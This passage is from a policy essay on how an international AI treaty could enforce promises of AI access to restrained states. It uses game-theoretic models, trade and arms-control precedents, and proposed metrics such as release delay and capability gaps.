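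Higher tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua more than the United States, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and patents instead. Antigua received formal permission in January 2013 and had not used it ten years later. Brazil would have more leverage under an AI treaty if the United States and China cared whether it restarted its data centers.

Arbitrators could use the same method to set the size of a suspension. In the earlier example, they would let Brazil restart 40 units, equal to the providers' shortfall. If the treaty had promised only "access to advanced AI" without stating a quantity, the two sides' estimates of the shortfall could differ as much as they did in Antigua's case.

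### When the decider is deadlocked

A treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the decider cannot decide. If the restrained party's duty stays in place, the provider benefits from every delay, because it goes on receiving restraint without delivering. If the duty lapses, the provider has to persuade the decider in time, and the restrained party has little reason to cooperate with the inquiry. Existing rules go both ways:

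| Decision | Result of a deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council vote on keeping Iran's UN sanctions lifted | Sanctions return | The states complaining about Iran |
| Choice of experts to monitor those sanctions | Nobody monitors them | Iran |
| Adoption of a trade ruling before 1995 | The ruling has no effect | The losing state |
| Adoption of a WTO panel ruling since 1995 | The ruling takes effect | The winning state |
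| Appointment of WTO appeal judges | Appeals remain undecided | The losing state, if it appeals |

Resolution 2231 also provides for the case where no Council member acts, which can have the same effect as deadlock. If no member had proposed a resolution on Iran's sanctions within ten days of the notification, the Council's president would have had to propose one.

Before 1995, any member of the world trade system, including the one that had lost, could block a ruling. Governments ended that veto when they created the WTO. A panel's ruling now takes effect unless the loser appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

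WTO members appoint the judges of the organization's Appellate Body by consensus. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses a case can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, China, Brazil and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

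The Iran sanctions have a similar weakness. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning automatically, but they could stop the Security Council from appointing monitors. A default rule protects only the decision it covers, and a determined state will look for a later step that still needs its consent. Negotiators could reduce this risk by choosing the arbitrators and inspectors when they sign the treaty and keeping them in office until successors take over.

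The default also has to suit who votes. Suppose the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues copied the Iran rule for Brazil's benefit, so that Brazil's duty lapsed 30 days after Brazil complained unless the Executive Council voted to keep the duty. At first, the Council's only members would be the two states Brazil was complaining about, and they could vote to keep it. The rule would help Brazil only if the vote also needed the support of states that had made no promise of access. Most of those states would be restrained parties too, and some might let Brazil's duty lapse in the hope that Brazil would later do the same for them.

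## When suspending restraint endangers the state that suspends it

Suppose an arbitrator finds that the United States and China have not delivered the computing power they promised Brazil. Brazil would then be allowed to restart its data centers, but it might prefer to leave them off, because a large AI system built there could harm Brazilians as easily as Americans. If the United States and China expect Brazil to leave the data centers off for its own safety, Brazil's right to restart them gives the two countries no reason to deliver the computing power.

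### A model with four numbers

Treat the United States and China as a single provider, and measure everything in billions of dollars a year:

- *g* is what Brazil gains by resuming the activity.
- *h* is the expected harm that resuming adds for Brazil. A 1% chance of a $400 billion disaster, for example, counts as 4.
- *H* is the expected harm that it adds for the provider.
- *k* is what it costs the provider to keep its promise.

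Brazil's threat to suspend is credible only if g is greater than h. The threat moves the provider only if keeping the promise costs less than the harm it expects from breaking it:

H × chance that Brazil suspends > k

| Situation | g | h | H | k | Would Brazil suspend? | Does the provider deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger | 10 | 4 | 20 | 15 | Yes, it would gain 6 | Yes, it pays 15 to avoid 20 |
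| Greater danger to Brazil | 10 | 12 | 20 | 15 | No, it would lose 2 | No, it expects no suspension |
| Brazil far behind the frontier | 10 | 4 | 2 | 15 | Yes, it would gain 6 | No, it would rather suffer 2 than pay 15 |

The threat works when the danger is moderate, and Brazil never has to carry it out. The provider only has to believe that the chance of Brazil suspending is above 75%, which makes the expected harm greater than 15. When Brazil is far behind, h would probably also be lower than 4. That would make Brazil's threat even more credible, but the provider would still ignore it.

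The difficulty is that the same danger usually determines both h and H. Start from the moderate case and multiply both harms by d. Brazil's threat stays credible while 4d is less than 10, so d must be below 2.5. It moves the provider while 20d is more than 15, so d must be above 0.75. Below that range the provider ignores the threat, and above it Brazil would not carry it out. Such a range exists only if

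H ÷ h > k ÷ g

In the example, H ÷ h is 5, which is above the required 1.5. But Finke assumes that the important risks from AI threaten all of humanity, not only the states that develop it. If both governments expect to lose equally, H ÷ h is 1. Any harm below 10 is then too small to make the provider pay 15, and any harm above 10 stops Brazil from suspending. The threat to suspend can then work only if the promise costs the provider less than Brazil would gain by resuming.

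But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. Brazil would have a lot of leverage if its government thought the warnings exaggerated (a low h) and the American government believed them (a high H). The whole approach has the drawback of rewarding the governments that take the danger least seriously and giving cautious ones a reason to hide their concern.

Coercion may also cost the provider less than delivering what it promised. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could suppress AI development elsewhere. If sanctions that cost the provider 5 would keep Brazil's data centers off, the provider would choose them over keeping a promise that costs 15. A treaty would therefore have to forbid members from punishing a state that suspends its restraint after a finding that the provider failed to deliver, though a provider that had already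 broken one promise might break this rule too.

### Why harsher threats are less credible

Economists have found the same difficulty in environmental treaties. Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that punishing a state for breaking a treaty usually harms the states that punish it. Larger violations call for harsher punishments, which hurt the punishers more, so the threat to impose them is less credible. As a result, cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains.

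The punishers can also change their minds. After failing to deliver, the provider could suggest that everyone carry on as before. If Brazil would lose 12 and gain only 10 by suspending its restraint, it would do better to agree, even if its threat had been sincere.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members avoided this problem. Members worried that production of the banned chemicals would move to states outside the treaty, so cutting off trade with those states served their own interests. But the ban helped only against states that stayed out. Barrett thinks that once the protocol included payments to developing countries, the main problem became getting rich countries to pay. Poor countries had no equally convenient threat to use against them.

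### Automatic suspension

A treaty could end Brazil's duty automatically after a finding of failure, but Brazil's government would still have to decide whether to switch on its data centers. If it expected to lose by resuming, it could keep them off under its own law.

The threat would be stronger if that law lapsed at the same time. A company with an idle data center would get most of the gain from restarting it and bear little of the national harm. It would probably restart unless Brazil's Congress passed a new ban in time, and a divided Congress might not. The provider would then face a real chance of suspension even though it would harm Brazil.

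That chance would remain if the provider defaulted for reasons no threat could change, such as a legislature's refusal to approve the money. In the case of greater danger, Brazil would then lose 2 and the provider 20 because the provider broke a promise that would have cost 15 to keep. An arbitrator's mistake could do the same damage. Automatic suspension is easiest to accept when the danger is modest, but Brazil's threat is then already credible without it.

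### Partial suspension

Brazil could instead resume only the least dangerous activities, using the training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft as steps. The numbers below are invented, but the last row matches the case of greater danger.

| What Brazil resumes | g | h | Brazil's net gain | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP without foreign approval | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
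| All runs up to 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Runs of any size | 10 | 12 | −2 | 20 |

They assume that danger grows faster than profit as training runs get larger. This is plausible for the first two steps. The draft already lets inspectors approve runs in the first range, and developers have published models in the second. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained with the same amount of computing power more capable over time, so a step that was safe when negotiators wrote the treaty might not be ten years later.

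With these numbers, Brazil would gain most by stopping at the second step, so its threat is credible again, but the provider would now lose only 9 if Brazil carried it out. That is enough to protect a promise that requires the provider to give up 6, such as limited access to an existing model, but not one that requires it to give up 15. Partial suspension therefore suits promises that require the provider to give up relatively little.

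Going step by step also gives the provider time to reconsider, although Iran's gradual steps after 2018 did not bring back its sanctions relief. Brazil also cannot fully reverse each step. It can stop training new models, but its engineers will keep what they have learned, and copies of the weights may already have spread.

### Proportional response

A proportional response does not by itself make a threat credible. If the provider delivers half of what it promised and Brazil restarts half of its data centers, Brazil's gain might fall from 10 to 5 and its harm from 12 to 6, so it would still lose. A proportional response helps if the first machines to restart are the least dangerous, or if someone else makes up for the restraint that Brazil gives up.

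Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, show how the second possibility could work. In their model, countries cut emissions in one period after another, and each country benefits from the total cut. When one falls short, a rule they call Linear Compensation resets what everyone owes in the next period:

new duty = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

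Suppose three countries each have a target of 10 and the factor is 1.5. One of them delivers only 7, a shortfall of 3, so the average shortfall is 1. In the next period it owes 10 + 1.5 × (3 − 1) = 13, and the other two owe 10 + 1.5 × (0 − 1) = 8.5 each, so the total is still 30. If all three comply, each owes 10 again in the following period.

The two compliant countries punish the third by cutting emissions less, but they don't suffer more climate change, because the third cuts more. They would lose by forgiving it, so it cannot persuade them to drop the punishment. The Kyoto Protocol's rule was weaker. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall later, while the others' duties stayed the same. Heitzig and colleagues point out that total cuts would then exceed the best level, which gives every country a reason to renegotiate. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties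 and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that the penalized country could insist on a looser target for the next period, which would make the penalty meaningless.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that no country or group of countries can gain by departing from Linear Compensation. The proof assumes that everyone can see what each country has contributed, that the cost of an additional emissions cut is the same everywhere, and that emissions can rise without limit if a country keeps defaulting. The rule also takes the initial targets as given, although governments may find those the hardest thing to agree on.

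An AI treaty could copy the idea. If the provider fell 40 units short, Brazil could restart 40 units of its computing power while the provider shut down 40 of its own. The world's total would not change, so Brazil would gain without adding much to the danger. But the provider would have to accept extra restraint after refusing to keep a promise. In the theory, it accepts because the other countries would otherwise keep reducing their efforts until the provider lost more than it had saved. Brazil cannot make that threat if it is far behind the frontier.

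Hardware might solve this problem. Finke mentions proposals to give members keys to each other's AI infrastructure, which they could halt by withholding the keys. If Brazil held the keys to 40 units in American data centers, it could enforce the exchange itself. Finke does not assume such a system will exist, and the United States would be reluctant to build one that gave Brazil this power.

The exchange also keeps the danger constant only if danger depends on the world's total computing power. Reciprocity works well when each contribution adds a similar amount to the common good. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* describes a rule for this case, under which each of two unequal players contributes the same fraction of its resources as the other did in the previous round. But if a single reckless project could cause a catastrophe, adding a Brazilian developer would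 make the world more dangerous even if an American one had to shrink.

### Suspending a different duty

Brazil could keep its data centers off and withhold something else the provider wants. World trade rules work this way. Barrett gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002, which WTO panels ruled against. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to start in December 2003.

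In Barrett's view, a tariff harms only its target, whereas a punishment under a climate treaty can also hurt states that have complied. The claim about tariffs is slightly too strong, since Europeans would have paid more for oranges, but a tariff on oranges would not have endangered anyone in Argentina.

An AI treaty might give Brazil few such duties to suspend. It could safely stop contributing to the treaty's budget, but the United States and China would hardly notice. It could also bar inspectors, and the provider would then have to guess what was happening inside the data centers. If the provider saw a 30% chance that Brazil had secretly restarted them, and a restart would harm it by 20, its expected harm would be 6, less than the 15 it saves by not delivering. The provider might also take the missing inspections as evidence of a secret project and respond with sanctions or an attack.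 Brazil could reduce that risk by admitting inspectors from neutral countries, but their reports would reassure the provider and leave Brazil with little leverage.

Negotiators could instead add a duty for this purpose. Brazil might promise American and Chinese AI companies easy access to its market of more than 200 million people, and the treaty could let it withdraw that access after a finding that the provider had failed to deliver. If the provider would lose 16 by losing the market, it would do better to deliver. Brazil would also lose, because its own businesses would have fewer AI services to choose from, so its threat would be credible only if it could find other suppliers or earn something from the restriction. A smaller country could not rely on its market. Antigua won the right to suspend American copyrights but had not used it ten years later.

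### The reservations to the 1925 gas protocol

Many states once made their restraint conditional on other states' restraint. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Members agreed "to be bound as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads this as a contract that stops applying if one side breaks it. Many governments made this explicit in reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Under these reservations, a government would no longer be bound toward a state if that state's forces, or its allies' forces, violated the protocol. Britain, France and the Soviet Union made such reservations, according to FAS's *Geneva Protocol*. In practice, members had promised only not to use these weapons first, according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*.

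The threat of retaliation was credible because the protocol did not ban making or storing gas, so a state could keep enough to respond quickly. A state could also aim its response at the attacker and leave neutral countries largely unharmed. Germany's armed forces feared Allied retaliation in the Second World War, and this was probably one of several reasons Germany did not use gas on the battlefield against Britain or the Soviet Union. Germany was also short of raw materials, and many of its newest chemical agents were not ready to use when the war began.

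A right to retaliate did not help Ethiopia, which joined the protocol on September 20, 1935. Italy, already a member, invaded 13 days later and began dropping mustard gas from aircraft in December. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) cites a Soviet estimate that gas caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties. If Zanders is right about the contract, Ethiopia could lawfully have answered with gas, but most of its soldiers had traditional weapons, especially spears. Emperor Haile Selassie appealed to the League of Nations. The League, which decided by consensus, did not intervene. Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany.

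In the model's terms, Ethiopia's H was close to zero. A restrained party could end up in a similar position by keeping its promise. If Brazil had dismantled its chip clusters and its engineers had moved abroad, its right to restart would be of little use until it had rebuilt the clusters and recruited new engineers, which could take years.

China also lacked an effective threat of its own when Japan attacked it with gas, so it asked for American support. In a message in the US State Department's records, the Chinese government reported mustard gas at Ichang in October 1941 and new attacks in eastern China in 1942, and asked Washington to denounce them. Roosevelt (1942) went further in *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas*, warning that if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat the attacks as attacks on itself and retaliate "in kind and in full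 measure". A year later he extended the warning to every Axis power, according to Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*. It is hard to tell how much the warnings deterred Japan, but they gave China the backing of a state that could carry out the threat.

Weak restrained parties could also agree to suspend together. If ten states like Brazil each had an H of only 2, their combined H would be 20, enough to give the provider a reason to keep a promise that costs it 15. This works only if serving all ten costs about 15 in total. If access for each state costs 15, the provider would have to spend 150 to avoid a harm of 20.

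Governments later gave up most of their right to retaliate with these weapons. Members of the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons promise never to use them "under any circumstances", whatever other states do. Zanders reports that most parties have withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 protocol to avoid contradicting the newer treaties. NTI still lists 23 states with reservations, including China, India and the United States. The UN General Assembly voted 181 to none, with two abstentions, for *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which called on the remaining states to withdraw theirs. Israel and the United States had abstained when a committee voted on the same text, according to the United Nations.

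This history is an imperfect guide to AI treaties because the reservations made one state's restraint depend on another's identical restraint, not on a promise of money or technology. Still, the change to unconditional duties suggests that governments can come to value a firm ban more than a right to respond in kind. Governments could accept the change more easily because the newer conventions also banned the weapons themselves, so a member that gave up retaliation could expect its rivals to destroy their stocks.

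### States outside the dispute

Argentina has the strongest objection to letting Brazil suspend, because Argentina would become less safe despite having no part in the provider's default. In the moderate case, Brazil gains 10 by resuming, while Brazil and the provider together suffer a loss of 24. If all other states lose another 30, the total loss is 54. International law already treats some duties of restraint as owed to everyone because suspending them would harm states that had no part in the default.

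The reply is that unconditional restraint would leave Brazil with no remedy, and Brazil would have to keep meeting its obligations for the sake of Argentina's safety while getting nothing in return. Argentina may also find it easier to pressure Brazil than to pressure the United States, even though the United States caused the dispute. A government that foresees this may refuse to join the treaty, which would leave Argentina less safe from the start.

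Which argument is stronger depends partly on whether Brazil would join without the clause. Suppose Brazil's data centers would do Argentina 3 units of harm if they ran outside the treaty's limits. If the chance of this is 10% with the clause, Argentina's expected harm is 0.3. If, without the clause, the chance that Brazil stays out and runs them anyway is 20%, the expected harm is 0.6. Argentina should accept the clause whenever that second chance is greater than 10%. The case for the clause is much weaker for activities that might kill everyone, because even a small chance of suspension could be intolerable. Brazil's threat to resume them would not be very credible either.

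Argentina and other states that want Brazil to stay restrained could cover part of what the provider owes. A cost of 15 split among 30 states would be 0.5 each, less than the 3 that Argentina would lose if Brazil resumed. But each state would prefer to let the other 29 pay, and the provider might default more readily if it expected other states to cover its debt.

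## False claims of failure and token performance

Both sides can abuse a clause that releases Brazil from its duties when the United States and China fail to deliver. Brazil might cite a failure as a pretext for dropping a duty it already wanted to drop (pretextual invocation). The United States and China might meet the wording of a promise but provide little of what it was meant to provide (token performance).

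Lowering the threshold for failure makes it harder for one party to use a small shortfall as an excuse to stop complying, but easier for the other to get away with delivering too little. Suppose the providers have promised Brazil the use of 100 units of computing power, at a cost of $15 billion a year. If anything below 95 units counts as failure, the providers can withhold at most 5 units, which would save them $750 million a year. But a three-week outage would bring the year's average down to about 94 units, and a Brazilian government that had been waiting for an excuse could then restart all its data centers. If only deliveries below 50 units count as failure, an outage would have to last more than half the year to provide that excuse. But the providers could then deliver only 50 units every year, saving $7.5 billion a year, and Brazil would have no remedy.

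With a threshold of 80%, the providers could still save $3 billion without releasing Brazil, and an outage of about ten and a half weeks would still release it. Limiting the size of the response helps more. If Brazil may restart only as many units as the providers failed to deliver, the three-week outage lets it restart six, which is little use to a government that wanted to restart all 100. Negotiators could then set a high threshold with less fear of the loophole that rich countries saw during the ozone talks of 1990. But like any proportional clause, this works only for duties that a state can partly suspend.

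### Telling a pretext from a grievance

A pretextual claim can be true. The provider may really have failed, even if the restrained party is glad that it did. Motive still matters, because it helps predict whether the two sides can repair the bargain. If Brazil has a real grievance, it will probably return to its limits once the missing units arrive. If its government wanted to leave the bargain anyway, it will look for another excuse. Nobody can observe a government's motive directly, but four questions provide evidence of it:

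- **Timing:** Did the state drop its duty before or after the provider failed?
- **Preparation:** Had it prepared to drop the duty before the failure?
- **Remedy:** Did it ask for what the provider owed?
- **Resumption:** Did it return to the duty once the provider had delivered?

The Agreed Framework that North Korea and the United States signed in October 1994 is a difficult case because each accused the other of defaulting first. North Korea agreed to shut down its plutonium-producing reactors. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), it would get 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making material for bombs. The target date for the light-water reactors was 2003. NTI notes that North Korea had to comply fully with its inspection agreement only after a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. Until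 then, IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to verify the shutdown.

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. KEDO (2002), the consortium that supplied the oil and was building the reactors, called this a "clear and serious violation" and stopped the oil from December. On this account, North Korea broke the agreement while it was still receiving oil under it. The shutdown covered only the plutonium reactors and related facilities, but North Korea had also agreed to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment.

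North Korea's foreign ministry replied in a statement included in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, a collection of official statements. It said that the United States had honored none of the Framework's four articles. After eight years, builders had only prepared the site for the reactors. The United States had maintained its economic sanctions, although the two sides were supposed to normalize relations. It had promised assurances against nuclear attack and then listed North Korea as a possible target. It was also demanding inspections before delivering the first reactor's turbines and generators, although a confidential part of the agreement required it to deliver them first.

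This statement went too far. Four weeks later, the same ministry acknowledged that the United States had been honoring the article on oil, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002). The reactors weren't yet overdue either, but nobody could have expected them on time. Builders first poured concrete in August 2002, according to Scoop's *The 1994 Agreed Framework*, a commentary that takes North Korea's side. The Arms Control Association agrees that construction was far behind schedule.

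The tests give a different picture of each of North Korea's two nuclear programs:

| Test | Uranium enrichment | Restart of the plutonium reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Began years before the reactors were due | Came after the oil stopped |
| Preparation | Secret work from the mid- or late 1990s | Little needed, since the reactor was still intact |
| Remedy | Asked for compensation for the reactor delays | Asked for a non-aggression treaty |
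| Resumption | Untested | Untested |

North Korea seems to have wanted the enrichment program regardless of American performance. The program could have been insurance against a default, since a cautious government might well have doubted that the reactors would come. North Korea did complain about the delays, and in 2001 its foreign ministry publicly demanded compensation for the lost electricity. But it kept the enrichment secret, and a secret program could not pressure the United States to perform.

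The plutonium restart looks more like a response to a grievance. North Korea had kept that reactor shut for eight years and restarted it only after losing the oil. But KEDO had stopped the oil because of the enrichment, which weakens North Korea's case. Nobody learned whether North Korea would have shut the reactor down again, because KEDO wanted it to dismantle the enrichment program before deliveries resumed, and North Korea wanted a promise of non-aggression first. KEDO then suspended the reactor project (KEDO 2003) and never finished it.

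A provider can use a pretext too. According to the encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement for the State Department until 2000, said the United States had known about the enrichment since 1998. Yet the United States kept supplying oil for four years. A new administration disliked the agreement and may have been looking for a reason to end it, but it may also have had better evidence than its predecessor.

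### Technology transfer on paper

Token performance is especially easy when a government promises only to encourage something. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires members to protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. Under Article 66.2, developed countries also "shall provide incentives" to their own companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries (LDCs), so that LDCs can build a viable technological base.

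The duty is binding, but *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018) points out that it does not oblige anyone to transfer technology. TRIPS also does not define "technology transfer" or "incentives". The first reports on what rich countries were doing appeared in 1999, after Haiti asked for them. Since 2003, members have had to report every year.

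Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, reviewed all 56 reports that rich countries submitted between 1999 and 2007. They listed 292 different programs as evidence of compliance:

| Programs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reported | 292 | 100% |
| Aimed specifically at LDCs in the WTO | 90 | 31% |
| Aimed at those LDCs and encouraging technology transfer | 64 | 22% |

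Even the 22% is generous, because Moon counted scholarships in technical fields and support for primary schools as technology transfer. Spain reported a patent database for Latin American countries, none of which was an LDC. Australia listed about $300 million in governance aid without explaining what technology it involved. Ireland said it did not transfer technology, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from other donors' programs. Only Sweden attributed a program directly to Article 66.2.

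These counts cannot show how much technology reached LDCs, since governments may have left useful programs out of their reports. But governments had good reason to list their best examples. A later review, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011), still found little evidence that the article had led rich countries to offer significant incentives beyond those they would have offered anyway.

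Watal and Caminero, who worked at the WTO, found that it received 239 of a possible 490 reports from 2003 to 2016, or 49%. That figure is somewhat unfair to the European Union, because the 490 includes a separate report from every member country in addition to the joint one. Without those national reports, the rate was 104 out of 126, or 83%. The reports' content was still very broad, and in 2016 it included support for elections in Zambia and for labor standards in Cambodian garment factories.

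The reported totals have grown since then. WTO (2023) counts more than 754 programs in the reports for 2018 to 2020 alone, with every LDC member among the beneficiaries. The higher totals do not show that LDCs received more technology, and governments can report the same program several times. The United States has argued that a country already in compliance does not have to do anything new. If so, a government can comply by relabeling aid it would have given anyway, a practice that has also come up in disputes over climate finance.

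LDCs have found this hard to challenge. In 2003 Bangladesh complained that the reports fell short of the basic requirements. The American delegate asked what was wrong with the US report, and Bangladesh never answered. Watal and Caminero attribute the lack of feedback to small delegations that have to cover many organizations. By late 2017, no LDC had told the WTO of any field study of whether the reported incentives had worked.

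LDCs obtained some relief from their own duties. In 2001 Zambia argued that LDCs would need more time to apply TRIPS if Article 66.2 was not producing a viable technological base. WTO members have repeatedly extended the deadline, and in their 2013 decision they mentioned LDCs' need for flexibility to create such a base. But LDCs had to negotiate each extension, and none depended on a finding that rich countries had failed to meet their obligations.

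### Why detailed metrics leave a gap

Better definitions would have excluded the patent database and the elections, but they would not have removed the problem, because a court can enforce only the letter of a contract. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Oliver Hart and John Moore distinguish perfunctory performance, which follows the letter, from consummate performance, which also follows the spirit. A firm that only installs a machine has performed perfunctorily. Consummate performance might include warning the customer about a likely fault, which a court could not have made the firm do.

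In their theory, a party that feels well treated performs in full, because doing so costs it little. A party that feels cheated retaliates by holding back whatever a court cannot enforce, which they call shading. Each side feels entitled to the best result that the contract allows, so vague wording leads to more resentment. Suppose a promise of "access to advanced AI" could mean services worth anything from $4 billion to $10 billion a year. Brazil feels entitled to 10 and the provider feels entitled to give 4. If they settle on 7, each feels cheated of 3. Let θ be the damage that a party does to the other for each dollar of resentment, here 0.5:

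total loss = θ × (highest value allowed − lowest value allowed) = 0.5 × (10 − 4) = $3 billion

A promise of exactly $7 billion in services would eliminate this loss, so detailed metrics help. But they also make the promise rigid. If a unit of computing power is worth much less in ten years, the provider can deliver all 100 units and still give Brazil very little. Reopening the terms would bring the resentment back. Metrics also can't cover everything. A provider could meet its targets for quantity and speed while answering Brazil's technical questions slowly and unhelpfully.

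Hart and Moore had commercial parties in mind, and governments may behave worse. A new president can resent a bargain that a predecessor thought fair and tell officials to do the minimum.

### Possible remedies

Negotiators could measure outcomes instead of activities. *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026) proposes judging TRIPS by its measured effects on developing countries, including on their access to medicines and capacity to innovate. Such a test makes token performance harder, because a provider cannot pass it just by holding a workshop. But outcomes also depend on the recipient. If a provider trains 500 Brazilian engineers and Brazil then cuts their pay so sharply that they emigrate, the outcome is poor even though the provider did its part. A government that wanted a pretext for not meeting its own obligations could cause such a failure deliberately.

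Recipient sign-off, under which a delivery counts only once Brazil accepts it, has a similar drawback. Brazil knows better than anyone whether a service is useful, but a government that wanted to restart its data centers would refuse to sign. A poorer government that feared losing other aid might accept useless services. The treaty could count a delivery as accepted after 60 days of silence and send reasoned refusals to an independent expert. It would then have to fund advisers for weak administrations, because countries in the position of the LDC delegations at the WTO would otherwise miss the deadline.

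A treaty could also require a provider to show that it took all practicable steps. The climate convention has such a duty for technology transfer. Li (2026), in *Transparency Without Results*, reviewed developed countries' first reports under the Paris Agreement's newer rules and found that countries could satisfy the procedure without showing results. About 45% of the technology support they listed was still "ongoing". Li concludes that this support had not yet reached developing countries, though some of the projects may have delivered part of it.

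Such a duty shows whether the provider tried, but Brazil lacks the computing power whether or not it did. The duty is more useful as a check on pretext if the restrained party must also show that it asked for the missing help and cooperated with attempts to deliver it. In the 1997 article *The Montreal Protocol*, Khosla complained that developing countries had to report on their progress while industrialized countries felt no need to be open about theirs. A treaty could require the same record from both sides.

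Trade law has a remedy for token performance, the non-violation complaint. In it, a WTO member argues that another member has deprived it of a benefit it could expect, even if the other member has broken no rule. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) describes such complaints as protecting the spirit of an agreement. Members had agreed not to bring them under TRIPS, but that moratorium lapsed on March 30, 2026, according to SUFE's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026). An LDC could now try one over Article 66.2, although members disagree about the legal position. Many developing countries wanted to keep the moratorium because richer members could use the same vague standard against their public health policies.

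The best protection against pretext is to end Brazil's right to suspend its obligations as soon as the provider delivers what was missing. A false grievance would then gain Brazil only time. No one would need to prove what its government had intended, and Brazil would be in breach if it refused to resume. The provider should also have to make up past shortfalls. Otherwise it could withhold 40 units for two years and deliver them just before Brazil restarted its data centers.

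The rule is less effective where a short suspension has permanent effects. After restarting its reactor, North Korea claimed to have extracted plutonium from its spent fuel, and no later delivery of oil could have reversed that. The rule's effectiveness also depends on how the treaty defines delivery. If token performance could satisfy the provider's original promise, it could also end a suspension.

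## Access and sharing duties that leading AI powers could be measured against

To avoid a vague promise of "access to advanced AI", negotiators would have to choose something to measure, and there are at least eight candidates:

| Duty | Unit | Source of data | How a provider could cheat | Security objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on delay | Days from a model's first use at home to its availability in Brazil | Release dates and test accounts in Brazil | Release a weaker version abroad | Criminals could get new abilities before defenses are ready |
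| Limit on capability gap | Months behind the best model | Independent tests | Submit one version for testing and serve another | A small gap leaves little time to find dangers |
| Computing time | Hours on a standard chip, or a share of total capacity | Meters and usage logs | Offer old chips or off-peak hours | Brazil could train a banned model |
| Price | Dollars per completed task | Price lists and bills | Keep the price low but slow down the service | Misuse becomes cheaper too |
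| Money | Dollars paid | Bank records | Relabel existing aid | Brazil could spend it on chips |
| Staff training | People still working in the field two years later | Employers and surveys | Count one-day workshops | Nobody can take back skills |
| Safety tools | Tools in regular use in Brazil | Brazilian laboratories | Hand over outdated tools | Details could help people evade them |
| Model weights | Files that run and match the original's test scores | Trial runs | Hand over an obsolete model | Nobody can take back copies |

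The choice of unit matters because AI changes quickly. A promise that looks generous when Brazil signs can be worth very little a year later, or cost the provider far more than expected.

### Delay and capability gap

A limit on how long access can be delayed is the easiest duty to check. If the treaty gave Brazil access to each new model within 90 days of its American release, a test account in São Paulo would show whether the provider had met the deadline.

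But the same delay costs Brazil more when AI improves faster. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, it therefore grows about tenfold:

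2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

If the best American model could complete 20-hour tasks, a model a year behind could complete tasks of only about two hours. Before 2024, the length of tasks the best models could complete grew about threefold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. A negotiator willing to accept a threefold gap could have agreed to a 12-month delay then, but could agree to less than six months now.

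A limit on the capability gap would adjust to such changes. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap equals about six months of progress. Among models that do not reason step by step before answering, the best score rose by six points a year, so the same gap would have equaled 14 months of progress.

Two models from the summer of 2026 show how such a limit would work. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when the best American model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5. That gap of 5.2 points is equivalent to about 4.4 months, so a provider that supplied Kimi K3 would have met a six-month limit. But both scores have margins of error, and at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the gap could have been anywhere from zero to about nine months. A single test result could therefore release Brazil from its treaty duties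 by mistake, so the treaty should require a clear margin or several results.

*General capability* (Lewis 2026) objects that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so one extra point may represent a large improvement at one level and a trivial one at another. Negotiators can avoid most of this problem by counting months directly. The best American score first passed 157.3 on March 5, 2026, and Kimi K3 came out on July 16, which also gives a lag of about 4.4 months. This method requires only that the index rank models in the right order.

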